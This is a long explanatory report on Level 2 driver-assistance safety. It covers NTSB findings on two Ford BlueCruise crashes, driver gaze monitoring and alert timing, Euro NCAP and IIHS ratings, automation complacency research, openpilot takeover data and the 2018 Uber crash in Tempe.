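Ford's intelligent cruise control adjusts the car's speed to the posted limit plus a tolerance the driver chooses. It gets the limit from a map and from a camera that reads road signs. If the two differ, it uses the camera's reading.

The car did not record whether the feature was on, so the NTSB had to infer it. With a 45 mph limit and the highest tolerance, intelligent cruise control would have held the car to 65 mph. The car was doing 71 to 72 mph, so the NTSB concluded that the feature was off.

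That conclusion depends on the camera having read the signs. The map still gave the old limit of 55 mph, so if the camera had missed every sign, the highest tolerance would have allowed 75 mph. The NTSB thought the camera should have read them because they were clearly visible, and that seems more likely. But the car didn't record the limit it had detected either, so there is no way to check.

Either way, Ford's design let the driver go far too fast. She could leave intelligent cruise control off and still use BlueCruise. If she had turned it on and chosen the highest tolerance, she could have driven through the work zone at 65 mph without breaking any of Ford's rules.

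How much would 65 mph have helped? A car's kinetic energy is half its mass times the square of its speed, so it rises faster than the speed does. The NTSB also estimated that the road's shape allowed a clear view of the Elantra from at least 524 feet, which gives the longest time that a driver at each speed could count on:

| Speed | What it represents | Kinetic energy, compared with 45 mph | Time to cover 524 feet |
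|---|---|---|---|
| 45 mph | The posted limit | 1.0 | 7.9 seconds |
| 65 mph | The limit plus Ford's highest tolerance | 2.1 | 5.5 seconds |
| 72 mph | About the actual speed | 2.6 | 5.0 seconds |

Slowing from 72 mph to 65 would have cut the energy by about 18% and gained half a second, while slowing to 45 would have cut it by about 61% and gained nearly three seconds. The car that swerved out of the way may have blocked the view for part of that time, so the driver probably had less time than the table shows.

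The difference is even greater once the brakes come on. Under the same hard braking, a car loses the same amount of energy with every foot it travels. Suppose a car going 45 mph brakes just early enough to stop before the obstacle. A car that starts braking from the same place at 65 mph will hit the obstacle at about 47 mph, and one that starts at 72 mph will hit it at about 56 mph.

Speed also affected which of the car's systems could help. Below Ford's 65 mph cut-off, the cruise control could have slowed the car for the stopped Elantra, if the sensors had detected it with enough confidence. By choosing a speed above 70 mph, the driver unknowingly gave up one of the ways the car could have braked. The highest tolerance would have put her speed right at the cut-off.

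Emergency braking was also more likely to work at the posted limit of 45 mph. European testers had tried such systems against a stopped car at up to about 50 mph, and American testers at only 25. The Mach-E did well in these tests. The NTSB concluded that at 45 mph the Mach-E's collision systems would have been more likely to warn the driver sooner or make the crash less severe. It could not say they would have prevented the crash, and the tests provide little evidence of how the systems perform on a dark road when another car swerves away.

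### The NTSB's advice and Ford's reply

The NTSB approved of some of the features that Ford didn't let drivers change. It praised Ford for restricting hands-free mode to mapped highways, because this restriction doesn't depend on drivers reading and obeying the manual. It also thought that checking the driver's gaze with a camera was better than relying only on the steering wheel.

The NTSB objected mostly to the choices Ford left to drivers. Drivers could turn off emergency braking while using BlueCruise, leave intelligent cruise control off, or set it to 20 mph over the limit. They could also use hands-free mode in work zones with reduced limits. Ford made drivers responsible for their speed, but this also required them to judge how well the car's sensors would work at that speed and at night. The NTSB did not think this was an effective safety strategy.

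In a letter of 14 April, the NTSB (2026) asked Ford to change the settings in new vehicles so that BlueCruise works only when emergency braking is on, and intelligent cruise control has tolerances that suit the system's abilities and the complexity of the road. It also asked Ford for better driver monitoring, and recommended that the US Department of Transportation issue guidelines for all makers of Level 2 systems, including on maximum speeds. The NTSB investigates crashes but can't order carmakers to make changes. NHTSA can, and it had three open investigations into BlueCruise at the time, according to Shepardson, a Reuters reporter.

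Ford promised to give the recommendations "serious consideration". In a statement in CarPro's *NTSB Cites Driver Inattention in BlueCruise Fatal Crashes* (2026), it stressed that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise" and that alcohol was a key factor, and it described BlueCruise as comparable to many other carmakers' systems. Noble reported that Ford also said drivers are always responsible for adjusting their speed to the road, and that no malfunction in emergency braking or intelligent cruise control had contributed to the crashes.

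Ford's defence is accurate as far as equipment failures go, since nothing in BlueCruise appears to have broken. The NTSB criticised the design, and a cruise control that allows 72 mph in a 45 mph zone can be working as its engineers intended. The point about alcohol fits Philadelphia much better than San Antonio, where police found no sign that the Ford's driver was intoxicated and the person who had been drinking was in the stopped car.

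Ford dealt with one complaint by requiring emergency braking in BlueCruise 1.4. The change is sensible, but it would not have saved anyone in these crashes, because emergency braking was on in both. Shepardson reported that Homendy told the March hearing the crashes would still have happened with the updated BlueCruise. A stricter speed tolerance would probably have mattered more in Philadelphia, if Ford had also required drivers to keep intelligent cruise control on. It would have made little difference in San Antonio, where the car was only about 5 mph over the limit.

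### When owners can change the code

Ford's customers can change only the settings Ford puts in the menu. Users of openpilot, driver-assistance software from comma.ai, can change much more. The software is open source, so anyone may read the code, alter it and share their own version. It runs on a separate device that connects to the steering and cruise control of many ordinary cars. Like BlueCruise, it is a Level 2 system.

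comma.ai publishes a safety policy with the code. Under this policy, the driver must stay alert and must always be able to take back control at once, by pressing the brake or the cancel button. The car must also not change course too quickly for the driver to react safely. The standard software includes driver monitoring, which alerts a distracted driver. But comma.ai warns that an alert driver is necessary for safe use and not enough to guarantee it.

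The policy also covers people who publish modified versions. As of 2025, comma.ai told these developers not to disable or weaken driver monitoring, and threatened to ban any who broke its safety rules, along with their users, from its servers.

Banning users gives comma.ai much less control than Ford has. A ban can cut someone off from comma.ai's online services, but their car can still run the altered software. If Ford decides that BlueCruise won't work without emergency braking, ordinary owners of new Fords have to accept it. comma.ai can make the same kind of decision for its standard version, but for other versions it relies largely on their developers to follow its policy.

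Open code makes the rules easier to inspect. After the two BlueCruise crashes, the NTSB needed Ford's help to retrieve and decrypt the cars' records, and Ford needed a special tool from the supplier of the monitoring system. Anyone who can read openpilot's code can find out how long a driver may look away before an alert. They would still have to test the trained model that estimates where the driver is looking, because its mistakes don't show up in the code.

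## How does a car check that its driver is watching?

The driver monitoring system in a Level 2 car has to infer attention from indirect signs, usually force on the steering wheel or the direction of the driver's head and eyes. A driver can pass both checks and still miss a stopped car in the lane ahead.

### Hands and eyes

The older method uses a torque sensor, which measures how hard the driver is twisting the steering wheel. People holding a wheel apply small forces to it even on a straight road, so a long period without them suggests that nobody is holding it. The sensor works in the dark and when the driver is wearing sunglasses. But it doesn't measure where the driver is looking, so it can't detect that someone with a hand on the wheel is reading the navigation screen. The system may also warn a driver who is watching the road but holding the wheel lightly.

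The NTSB has long objected to relying on torque alone. In 2020 it repeated an earlier recommendation that six carmakers using only torque find a more effective method. It considers the response of five of them acceptable so far.

The newer method uses a camera pointed at the driver's face. On the 2022 Mustang Mach-E, the camera sits on top of the steering column. Software estimates the driver's head position and eye direction, then assigns the gaze to a zone. Ford's system counts the driver as attentive only when the gaze is in the windshield zone. Other zones include the central screen, the instrument panel behind the wheel, the front side windows and the footwells.

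Eyes are harder to track than heads because they are much smaller. Engineers call a look that turns the whole head an "owl" movement and one that moves mainly the eyes a "lizard" movement. Seeing Machines, a company that makes monitoring systems, reports in its research summary *European NCAP Driver State Monitoring Protocols* (2026) that lizard movements are more common, so a camera system that tracks only the head will miss a large share of distraction.

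Even a system that tracks the eyes is imprecise. The Mach-E's estimate of gaze direction can be wrong by up to 4.1 degrees, or about 2.6 inches at the distance of the windshield's lower edge. The NTSB asked one driver to look at five marked points in a Mach-E, placed far enough from the edge to allow for this error, and the software assigned all five to the correct zone. The test was very small, but it suggests that the basic tracking worked. The NTSB also found that the camera system could classify a driver looking at a phone as watching the road.

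A driver can also look at the road without understanding what is on it. The NTSB cites laboratory studies in which people watched very short clips of driving. When half the clips contained a hazard, viewers could usually spot it in less than half a second. When only 1% did, viewers missed 57% of the hazards, even though the hazards were sudden and obvious. Driving on an empty highway at night is much more like the 1% condition, because hazards are rare.

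After a long look away from the road, drivers react more slowly to hazards, even those that appear after they look back. In a simulator study by Horrey and Wickens, also cited by the NTSB, drivers steered for themselves, and hazards appeared only after they had looked back at the road, about 2.5 seconds before a collision would occur. Drivers who had looked inside the car for less than 1.1 seconds responded in 1.5 seconds on average, and none of them crashed. Those who had looked away for more than 1.6 seconds took 2 seconds and crashed more often.

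### Ford's five-second timer

Once the software has estimated where the driver is looking, the rules for what to do next can be very simple. BlueCruise 1.0 used a timer:

1. Estimate which zone the driver is looking at.
2. If it is the windshield, set the timer to zero. One observation lasting 0.2 seconds is enough.
3. If it is any other zone, let the timer run.
4. At 5 seconds, show a warning on the instrument panel and sound a chime. If the driver is already looking at the instrument panel, show only the warning, and add the chime 3 seconds later if they still haven't looked up.
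5. If the driver keeps looking away, make the sound continuous and add an alert that the driver can feel.
6. If that fails too, brake to 6.2 mph, or to a complete stop if the lane lines are not visible.

Ford told investigators about one exception. If the chime sounds while the driver is looking far from the road, such as at the floor, the driver has to look at the road for longer to reset the timer.

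These rules work well for a driver who doesn't look up at all, but badly for one who keeps looking up and down, because the timer doesn't include earlier looks away. Looking up for two-tenths of a second stops the count, but that may be too short to notice that a car ahead isn't moving.

### The San Antonio crash

On the evening of 24 February 2024, a 44-year-old man left a friend's home in San Antonio to drive his Mach-E back to Houston. His Texas driving record showed no crashes or moving violations. About half an hour into the drive, he was heading east on Interstate 10 in hands-free mode, following directions on the central screen to a charging station.

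A 1999 Honda CR-V had stopped in the middle lane of three. The NTSB couldn't establish why, but the Honda's driver had a blood alcohol level of 0.326 grams per decilitre, about four times the level at which Texas presumes impairment. The road was straight, dry and lit, and traffic was sparse. Approaching drivers had a clear view of the Honda from 1,300 feet away, about 12 seconds at the Ford's speed.

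At least some of the Honda's rear lights were probably on. Police video showed a hazard light flashing after the crash, and investigators found a stretched filament in one of the bulbs, which happens when a hot filament takes a sudden blow.

A woman in a Chevrolet Cruze reached the Honda first and narrowly missed it by quickly changing lanes to the right. In her mirror, she then saw the Ford hit it. Her estimates of how much later this happened ranged from 5 to 15 seconds. She didn't remember seeing any lights on the Honda. The NTSB concluded that the Ford was too far back for her car to have blocked its driver's view of the Honda until the last moment.

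The Ford's monitor sounded a chime and displayed a warning 29 seconds before impact and again 8 seconds before. The Ford hit the Honda at almost 75 mph, and the Honda spun, overturned and stopped on its roof 143 feet away. The Honda's driver died, and the Ford's driver had minor injuries.

The Ford's driver told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all." Ford learned of the crash from his post on an owners' forum. Two weeks after speaking to police, he told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention to the road, though he might have glanced at the navigation screen. He didn't recall any alerts.

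The module that should have stored images of the road ahead recorded nothing about the crash, so investigators couldn't tell whether the sensors had detected the Honda or whether the forward collision warning had sounded.

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the driver's failure to respond because of distraction, probably from the navigation system. It attributed the distraction to overreliance on BlueCruise. It also cited the car's inability to detect and respond to the Honda and the Honda's position in the lane as contributing factors.

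### The last five seconds

The monitoring module did record the crash, and it stored the driver's gaze for the last five seconds before impact. The table applies Ford's rules to those looks:

| Seconds before impact | Where he looked | Length of look | Timer at the end of the look |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 to 3.6 | Central screen | 1.4 seconds | At least 1.4 seconds |
| 3.6 to 3.2 | Road | 0.4 seconds | 0 |
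| 3.2 to 1.6 | Central screen | 1.6 seconds | 1.6 seconds |
| 1.6 to 1.2 | Road | 0.4 seconds | 0 |
| 1.2 to 0.2 | Central screen | 1.0 second | 1.0 second |
| 0.2 to 0 | Road | 0.2 seconds | 0 |

He looked at the road for a total of one second, the sum of the individual looks listed in the analysis section of the NTSB's report. An earlier passage in the report gives a total of no more than 0.4 seconds.

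The look at the top of the table may have begun before the recording started. But the driver must have looked up after the alert at 8 seconds, or the alerts would have become more urgent. That look therefore lasted at most 4.4 seconds, too short to trigger an alert. After that, the timer never passed 1.6 seconds. The car traveled about 550 feet in those five seconds, and the software classified him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence.

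The driver kept looking back at the screen before he had seen enough of the road. None of the recorded looks at the screen was alarming by itself, since each was shorter than two seconds, the limit NHTSA's guidelines for in-car screens recommend for a single look away from the road.

The alert at 8 seconds shows that detecting distraction is only part of the problem. The driver was then almost 900 feet from the Honda and had room to stop. Stopping from 75 mph takes about 300 feet of firm braking, plus roughly 200 feet while the driver reacts. He apparently looked up long enough to end the alert without realising that a stationary car was in his lane. Because looking up also restarted the sequence of alerts, this one was no stronger than the one 21 seconds earlier.

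### Counting repeated looks

The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP), which rates new cars for safety, has a rule for this pattern. As the NTSB describes it, a monitor should detect when a driver has looked away from the road for a total of 10 seconds in any 30-second period. The count restarts only after the driver has looked at the road for 2 continuous seconds.

None of the San Antonio driver's recorded looks at the road came close to 2 seconds. He was looking away for four seconds in every five. At that rate, the count would have reached 10 after about 12.5 seconds, while Ford's timer would have kept returning to zero.

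The NTSB estimated that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. It had no continuous record of his gaze, so it added the 4 seconds from the table to the length of the long looks that triggered the two alerts. Each of those looks lasted at least 5 seconds, or at least 8 if he was looking at the instrument panel.

This estimate includes a few seconds from before the 30-second window, because the driver had already been looking away for several seconds when the car alerted him 29 seconds before impact. Counting only the time within the window gives 10 to 13 seconds, plus any other looks away that the car didn't record. That is still enough to reach Euro NCAP's limit.

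Whether the rule would have warned him in time depends on what he did between the recorded looks:

- If he never looked at the road for 2 seconds between the alerts, the count would have reached 10 at least 8 seconds before impact, and possibly 14 seconds or more.
- If he did so between the alerts but not afterwards, the warning would have come in the last six seconds or not at all.
- If he looked at the road for 2 seconds just after the later alert, the count would have restarted and the rule would not have produced a warning before the crash.

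In the last case he would have spent 2 seconds looking down a straight, lit road with the Honda in view. People do miss things they are looking at, but a quick look up and back down seems more likely.

Euro NCAP is also stricter about single long looks away from the road. Its *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) requires a warning after 3 to 4 seconds, whereas Ford's system waited 5. Under the protocol, both alerts would have come at least a second earlier.

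A stricter monitor would probably have detected the pattern, but another chime might not have saved the Honda's driver, since the man in the Ford had already been given two. A running count seems more useful if it also triggers a stronger response, such as slowing the car when a driver keeps looking back at the screen.

In its April letters, the NTSB asked Ford to make its monitors warn drivers when short distractions add up, recognise when a driver is really looking at the road, and time all alerts to minimise how long drivers look away from the road. It asked NHTSA to require the same of every new car with Level 2 capability.

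Euro NCAP's rule is looser in practice than the NTSB's description suggests. Under the July 2026 protocol, a distraction ends when the driver has looked at the road long enough to interpret the situation fully, but the protocol doesn't specify 2 seconds. It also accepts alternatives to the 10-in-30 count. Under Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026), laboratories test each car using the reset time its maker declared.

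### The cost in extra alerts

Stricter rules also catch drivers who are doing nothing very dangerous. In a 2023 study summarised by Seeing Machines, Mulhall and colleagues measured how often people break Euro NCAP's limits in everyday driving. A single look away of 3 seconds or more occurred once every 1.1 hours, and repeated looks away adding up to 10 seconds once every 4.8 hours.

On a five-hour drive, that would mean four or five alerts for long looks and about one for repeated looks. Ford's timer would already catch some of the long looks, so drivers would get at most a little over one extra alert an hour, which most people could probably tolerate.

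The number of alerts rises much more if the camera can't distinguish a look at a mirror from a look at the central screen. Drivers have good reasons to check their mirrors, and long looks at the rear-view mirror may even be protective. Counting these looks as distraction would almost triple the overall number of alerts, to around 15 on the same drive. Drivers who are repeatedly alerted for checking their mirrors may start ignoring the alerts or try to turn the system off.

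Seeing Machines sells precise eye tracking, so it benefits from the conclusion that cheaper systems annoy people, but the conclusion is plausible. The figures may be too low for Level 2 driving, since the NTSB cites several studies in which drivers looked away for longer when a Level 2 system was on, though more of the extra alerts would then be justified.

Euro NCAP also considers whether the monitoring annoys drivers. Its test drivers take each car onto public roads and note alerts that seem irrelevant, and it may withhold points if drivers would find the monitoring seriously unacceptable. It lets a car stop giving distraction warnings for the rest of a trip once the driver has acknowledged one, but only if the car's collision warning or emergency braking acts at least 0.2 seconds earlier when the driver looks away. This earlier response would help little in a crash like the one in San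 Antonio, where the braking system never responded to the stopped car.

### How 14 systems scored

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American insurers, rates the safeguards on Level 2 systems. For a good rating, IIHS's *Partial automation safeguards* requires a system to monitor both the driver's gaze and hands, give visual and audible warnings when the driver's attention leaves the road, and stop the car if the driver doesn't respond.

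Other requirements concern control of the car. The driver must start or confirm every lane change, and the system must not discourage the driver from steering. Cruise control must not restart by itself after a long stop or while the driver is looking away. The system must be unavailable above 80 mph or when the driver has switched off emergency braking or lane departure protection.

IIHS published its first ratings in March 2024, less than two weeks after the Philadelphia crash. None of the 14 systems earned a good rating overall:

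| Rating | Overall | Driver monitoring | Attention reminders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Acceptable | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Marginal | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Poor | 11 | 8 | 7 |

Lexus's Teammate with Advanced Drive was the only system rated acceptable overall. General Motors' Super Cruise and a version of Nissan's ProPILOT Assist were rated marginal.

IIHS president David Harkey said the fixes were "readily available" because at least one system had performed well in each category, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Most partial automation driving systems lack proper safeguards, IIHS reports* (2024). He slightly overstated the results for driver monitoring, where no system scored higher than acceptable.

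The two systems with that score were both Ford's, and one was BlueCruise on the 2021–24 Mach-E, the model that had just classified the San Antonio driver as attentive. No car in the test did better on driver monitoring, and BlueCruise also scored good for attention reminders. Its overall rating was poor, partly because of weaknesses elsewhere, such as letting drivers use it with emergency braking off. IIHS doesn't list repeated short looks in its requirements, so a high monitoring score may be a poor guide to how a car handles them.

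The tests also showed why IIHS wants cars to monitor both hands and eyes. According to the Cars.com article *Study*, Ford's systems did not react when drivers took their hands off the wheel, while the BMW and Mercedes systems did, but not when drivers looked away. The Mercedes had no camera watching the driver.

In January 2026, IIHS's ratings page still listed only the original 14 results, for cars from model years 2021 to 2024. Carmakers have changed both software and hardware since then, so the scores are a poor guide to new cars.

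### Drowsy and drunk drivers

A driver can face the road with open eyes and still be unfit to supervise the car. The Mach-E's camera system checked only for distraction. Ford's separate drowsiness feature looked for changes in how the driver steered, so neither system checked for drowsiness while BlueCruise was steering.

This leaves a small doubt about the San Antonio crash. The camera took one photograph of the driver, 2 seconds before impact, in which his left eye appears closed and his right eye partly open. The gaze data show him looking at the central screen at that moment, so he may have been looking down or blinking. A single photograph can't rule out sleepiness, but the NTSB's explanation of distraction fits the rest of the evidence better.

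Euro NCAP now awards points for detecting several of these conditions. A monitor should treat an eye closure of 1 to 2 seconds as a microsleep and one of at least 3 seconds as sleep. It should detect drowsiness by the time the driver passes 7 on the Karolinska scale, a nine-point measure of sleepiness. Of the 25 points available for driver monitoring, up to 15 are for detecting distraction, including phone use, and only 2 are for detecting impairment from alcohol or drugs.

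The evidence behind these points varies widely. For distraction and sleep, a test driver looks away or closes their eyes on a track, and the laboratory times how long the car takes to warn them. The driver also wears a randomly chosen accessory that might interfere with the camera. For drowsiness and drunkenness, the maker submits a file explaining how its system works, and Euro NCAP can choose to investigate further. Testing drunk drivers on a track would be dangerous, so a score for detecting impairment depends mostly on the maker's own evidence.

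There is some evidence that drowsiness alerts help. Seeing Machines cites a 2017 study of commercial vehicles by Fitzharris and colleagues, in which alerts in the cab reduced drowsiness events by 66%. Crashes would not necessarily fall by as much.

Detecting drunk drivers is harder because most drivers are sober. If 5 in every 1,000 drivers are drunk, a monitor that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of sober drivers would flag four or five drunk drivers and about ten sober ones. That many false alarms might be acceptable if the car only becomes quicker to brake, but much less so if it refuses to move. The NTSB wants new cars to be able to prevent or limit driving when they detect alcohol impairment.

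A monitor also needs time to judge how someone is driving. Euro NCAP allows a system up to 10 minutes of driving at 50 km/h (31 mph) or more at the start of each trip before it has to detect impairment. The drunk driver in Philadelphia had been on the highway for about three minutes when she hit the stopped cars.

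## Can people do the watching that is asked of them?

The driver of a Level 2 car may have to catch a rare mistake after hours without a problem. Plant operators and pilots had this job long before drivers did, and the research on them gives little reason to expect people to be good at it.

### Why good automation makes a worse supervisor

Engineers often automate a plant because they think its operators are slow and unreliable, but then leave those same operators the tasks the engineers couldn't work out how to automate. The psychologist Bainbridge (1983) pointed this out in *Ironies of Automation*, which was mainly about industrial plants. Operators there still had to watch the automatic controls and take over when something went wrong, and she argued that automation made them worse at both.

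Bainbridge relied on vigilance experiments, going back to Mackworth's work in 1950, which had shown that even highly motivated people can't keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour if very little happens on the display. An alarm can monitor the display for them, but then someone has to notice when the alarm stops working, and an operator who has seen it work for months won't be checking. Some managers made operators write down readings at intervals to keep them attentive, but Bainbridge noted that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

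The half-hour limit doesn't apply exactly to driving, because a road is much busier than a dial that hardly moves. But the events a Level 2 driver has to catch can be as rare as plant faults. In the laboratory studies described earlier, viewers missed over half the hazards when only 1% of clips contained one.

Taking over is harder because skills fade without practice. After months of watching an automated plant, a formerly experienced operator may handle the controls like a beginner. Operators also have to take over just when something unusual is happening, which calls for more skill than normal, and they need to know what the plant has been doing. Those who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this, whereas a driver may have only two or three seconds to understand the situation.

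Bainbridge also worried that operators of the first automated plants were relying on skills they had learned by running plants manually, and that later operators would never acquire those skills. Nearly all of today's Level 2 drivers likewise learned to drive in cars they had to steer themselves.

Researchers call it automation complacency when a person checks a system less after coming to rely on it. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) cites evidence of it from air traffic control, plane crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship. It also cites a 1993 study by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, in which people monitored several simulated industrial systems at once. Complacency tends to be lower in simple tasks, and people are worse at detecting failures when a system rarely fails.

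Complacent drivers stop trying as hard to watch, which is understandable because they find nothing wrong almost every time they check. This differs from the fading attention in vigilance experiments, where people try to keep watching and can't.

Better automation can make a car safer even if the driver pays less attention. Suppose a system makes a dangerous error every 100 miles and its driver misses one error in 100. One error then goes uncorrected every 10,000 miles. If engineers make the system 100 times more reliable, but the driver relaxes and misses half the errors, one goes uncorrected every 20,000 miles, so the car is only twice as safe. If the system becomes only ten times more reliable and the driver relaxes just as much, an error goes uncorrected every 2,000 miles, five times as often as at the start. The most dangerous system may therefore be one that is good enough for drivers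 to stop watching but still makes errors fairly often.

### What drivers do when the car is steering

Field studies have mostly recorded drivers doing ordinary things, such as eating and checking phones, though videos of drivers apparently asleep get a lot of attention. For *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025) analysed video of 29 drivers over four weeks. Three groups used different software versions of Pilot Assist, Volvo's Level 2 system. The researchers measured how often drivers took both hands off the wheel or did something else that needed their eyes and hands, comparing manual driving, adaptive cruise control alone and Pilot Assist in each half of the month.

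All three groups were more distracted when using Pilot Assist, according to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*. An earlier study had found that drivers became more distracted as they got used to the system, and some of the new results fitted that pattern. One group was about as distracted in the first two weeks as in the last two, but its drivers were doing other things for more than 30% of the time they used Pilot Assist. Reagan said the team couldn't be sure that the software versions explained the differences between groups.

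With only nine or ten people in each group, one unusual driver can change the result a lot. Drivers also choose when to switch the system on, and may do so on easy stretches of road where they would be tempted to look at a phone even without it. Still, more than 30% is far too much for a job that requires constant attention.

A second study followed 14 people who had never used Tesla's Autopilot or any similar system. They learned to time their responses to Autopilot's attention reminders so the warnings didn't escalate, according to the trade publication CLM (2024). This let them do other things while technically complying. The San Antonio driver's short looks at the road had much the same effect on Ford's timer, whether or not he intended it.

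Some owners don't seem to think constant watching is necessary at all. Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2024), in *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems*, surveyed about 200 regular users of each of three Level 2 systems. All three groups said they were more likely to do other things with the system on than when driving unassisted. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) reports how many said they were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving:

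| System | Share of users |
|---|---|
| General Motors Super Cruise | 53% |
| Tesla Autopilot | 42% |
| Nissan/Infiniti ProPILOT Assist | 12% |

With samples of this size, each figure could be off by roughly 4 to 7 percentage points by chance, so the gap between Nissan and the other two is much too large to be due to chance. The cause is less clear. Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, which may lead them to think the car needs less help, but people who like handing over control may also be more likely to buy a car that offers it. Owners who feel comfortable with the idea may also not act on it. But they had all used these systems regularly, and many had evidently not learned from experience that the car needed a driver.

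### How long does it take to take over?

Takeover time usually means the time between a car's request and the driver's first response at the controls. Wang and Zhou (2026) note in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* that it varies greatly with conditions. They cite a 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies, in which Zhang and colleagues measured the effects of how much time drivers had, what else they were doing, how the car alerted them and how urgent the situation was.

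Some drivers also take much longer than average to take over. In a 2017 study by Eriksson and Stanton, drivers took from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds in non-critical situations. At 70 mph, the fastest would have travelled about 195 feet before taking over, and the slowest about half a mile. People probably respond faster in an emergency, but a Level 3 system that gives only a few seconds' notice still has to handle drivers who don't.

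At Level 2 the car may issue no takeover request, and a driver who is looking elsewhere may use up most of the available time before starting to react.

A fast takeover can still be unsafe. Grabbing the wheel takes much less time than working out what is in the next lane, so a driver who looks up and swerves at once may hit a car they never saw. A driver who brakes hard without checking the mirror may be hit from behind. Researchers therefore also measure what drivers do after taking over, such as how hard they brake and how close they come to the car ahead.

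Wang and Zhou did this with 16,446 twenty-second clips of takeovers by 364 drivers, recorded on real roads by devices that run comma.ai's openpilot or a system based on it. In about two-thirds of the clips, the car's factory system was driving and the device only recorded. The researchers then excluded takeovers where the driver was simply turning, changing lanes or stopping at a light, which left 6,206.

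Of the drivers who braked or steered, 65.6% started before the system switched off. The median gap between the two was 0.08 seconds, and it partly reflects how each system responds to the pedal and wheel, so these figures are a poor measure of how quickly people react.

A more useful measure is time to collision, which is the gap to the car ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the one ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5% of these, the shortest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the handover. Wang and Zhou estimate that the median conflict took about two seconds to resolve, and that about a quarter lasted more than five seconds.

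This sounds worse than it is, because time to collision can keep falling even while a driver brakes hard enough to avoid a collision. If the gap is *s* and the closing speed is *c*, time to collision starts to rise only when the car slows, relative to the one ahead, at a rate above *c*²/*s*. Avoiding a collision takes only half that rate. Suppose a driver is closing at 20 mph on a car 150 feet ahead that is moving at a steady speed. Braking at about 0.09 g (9% of the acceleration due to gravity) is just enough to avoid contact, but time to collision keeps falling unless the driver brakes at more than about 0.18 g.

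The researchers reviewed 749 safety-critical takeovers and found that 43% involved rapid closing on a vehicle ahead. In 40% of these rapid-closing cases, time to collision fell below two seconds after the takeover. In about 30% of the rapid-closing cases, the recorded data also seemed to miss the vehicle ahead, register it late or otherwise disagree with the video. The researchers couldn't tell from the recordings whether a sensor or something else was at fault.

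Drivers tended to step in when it made sense to. Wang and Zhou built a model of how people brake after a takeover and found that drivers were more likely to take over when the car was closing faster than the model would have. But the dataset contains only takeovers, so it can't show how often drivers should have intervened and didn't. People who fit openpilot devices to their cars may also pay more attention to driving systems than most drivers do.

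### The Uber crash in Tempe

The drivers in these studies were private individuals, and some misunderstood their role. Uber's test operators in Arizona had three weeks of training, and the company paid them to watch the road.

On 18 March 2018, Rafaela Vasquez was alone in a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own driving system, which it intended to develop to Level 4. Uber told its operators to keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake. At 9:58 p.m., the car was travelling at about 44 mph along a dry, lit road in Tempe. Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk.

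The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away. The software kept changing its classification of her:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately along the next lane and not moving |
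| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Directly in the car's path |

Every time the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions, so it kept treating someone walking steadily across the road as a new object. The software also didn't account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber's operators said they regularly saw people do so.

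At 1.2 seconds before impact, avoiding the pedestrian would have required braking harder than 0.71 g, the system's limit. Uber had programmed the car to suppress braking for one second in such emergencies, to avoid violent braking for false alarms. During that second, the software checked the hazard and the operator was supposed to take over, but the car didn't alert her. When the second ended, the software calculated that it still couldn't avoid a collision within its limits. Uber had not designed the car to brake hard just to make a crash less severe, so 0.2 seconds before impact, the car sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually.

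Vasquez began looking down towards the bottom of the centre console about six seconds before impact. She looked up about one second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, killing her.

The Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking could detect pedestrians, but they switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo thought the two sets of radars might interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritise competing commands. When Volvo simulated the crash with its own system on, the car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 versions and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. But track tests by Thatcham Research, a British organisation, also found that the standard car avoided a pedestrian dummy or slowed down a lot before hitting it.

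Only the operator was left to prevent the crash, and she had been watching the road poorly for the whole trip. Video showed her looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. In roughly the last three minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times, once for 6.9 seconds. About 23 minutes before the crash, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down continuously for 26.5 seconds.

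Records showed that her account was streaming a television programme throughout the trip. She told investigators she had been using the car's tablet, but its data showed she hadn't touched it around the time of the crash. Her lawyers later said she was reading work messages on a company phone while the programme played on her own phone on the passenger seat, according to Newsday (2023). The NTSB concluded that her personal phone had distracted her. Reading work messages would also have taken her eyes off the road.

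The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond and prevent the crash. Vasquez had completed the route 73 times with the system driving and had received an award for her performance the previous year. Her behaviour looks more like complacency than like the fading attention in Mackworth's experiments, because she was already going long stretches without watching well before the crash.

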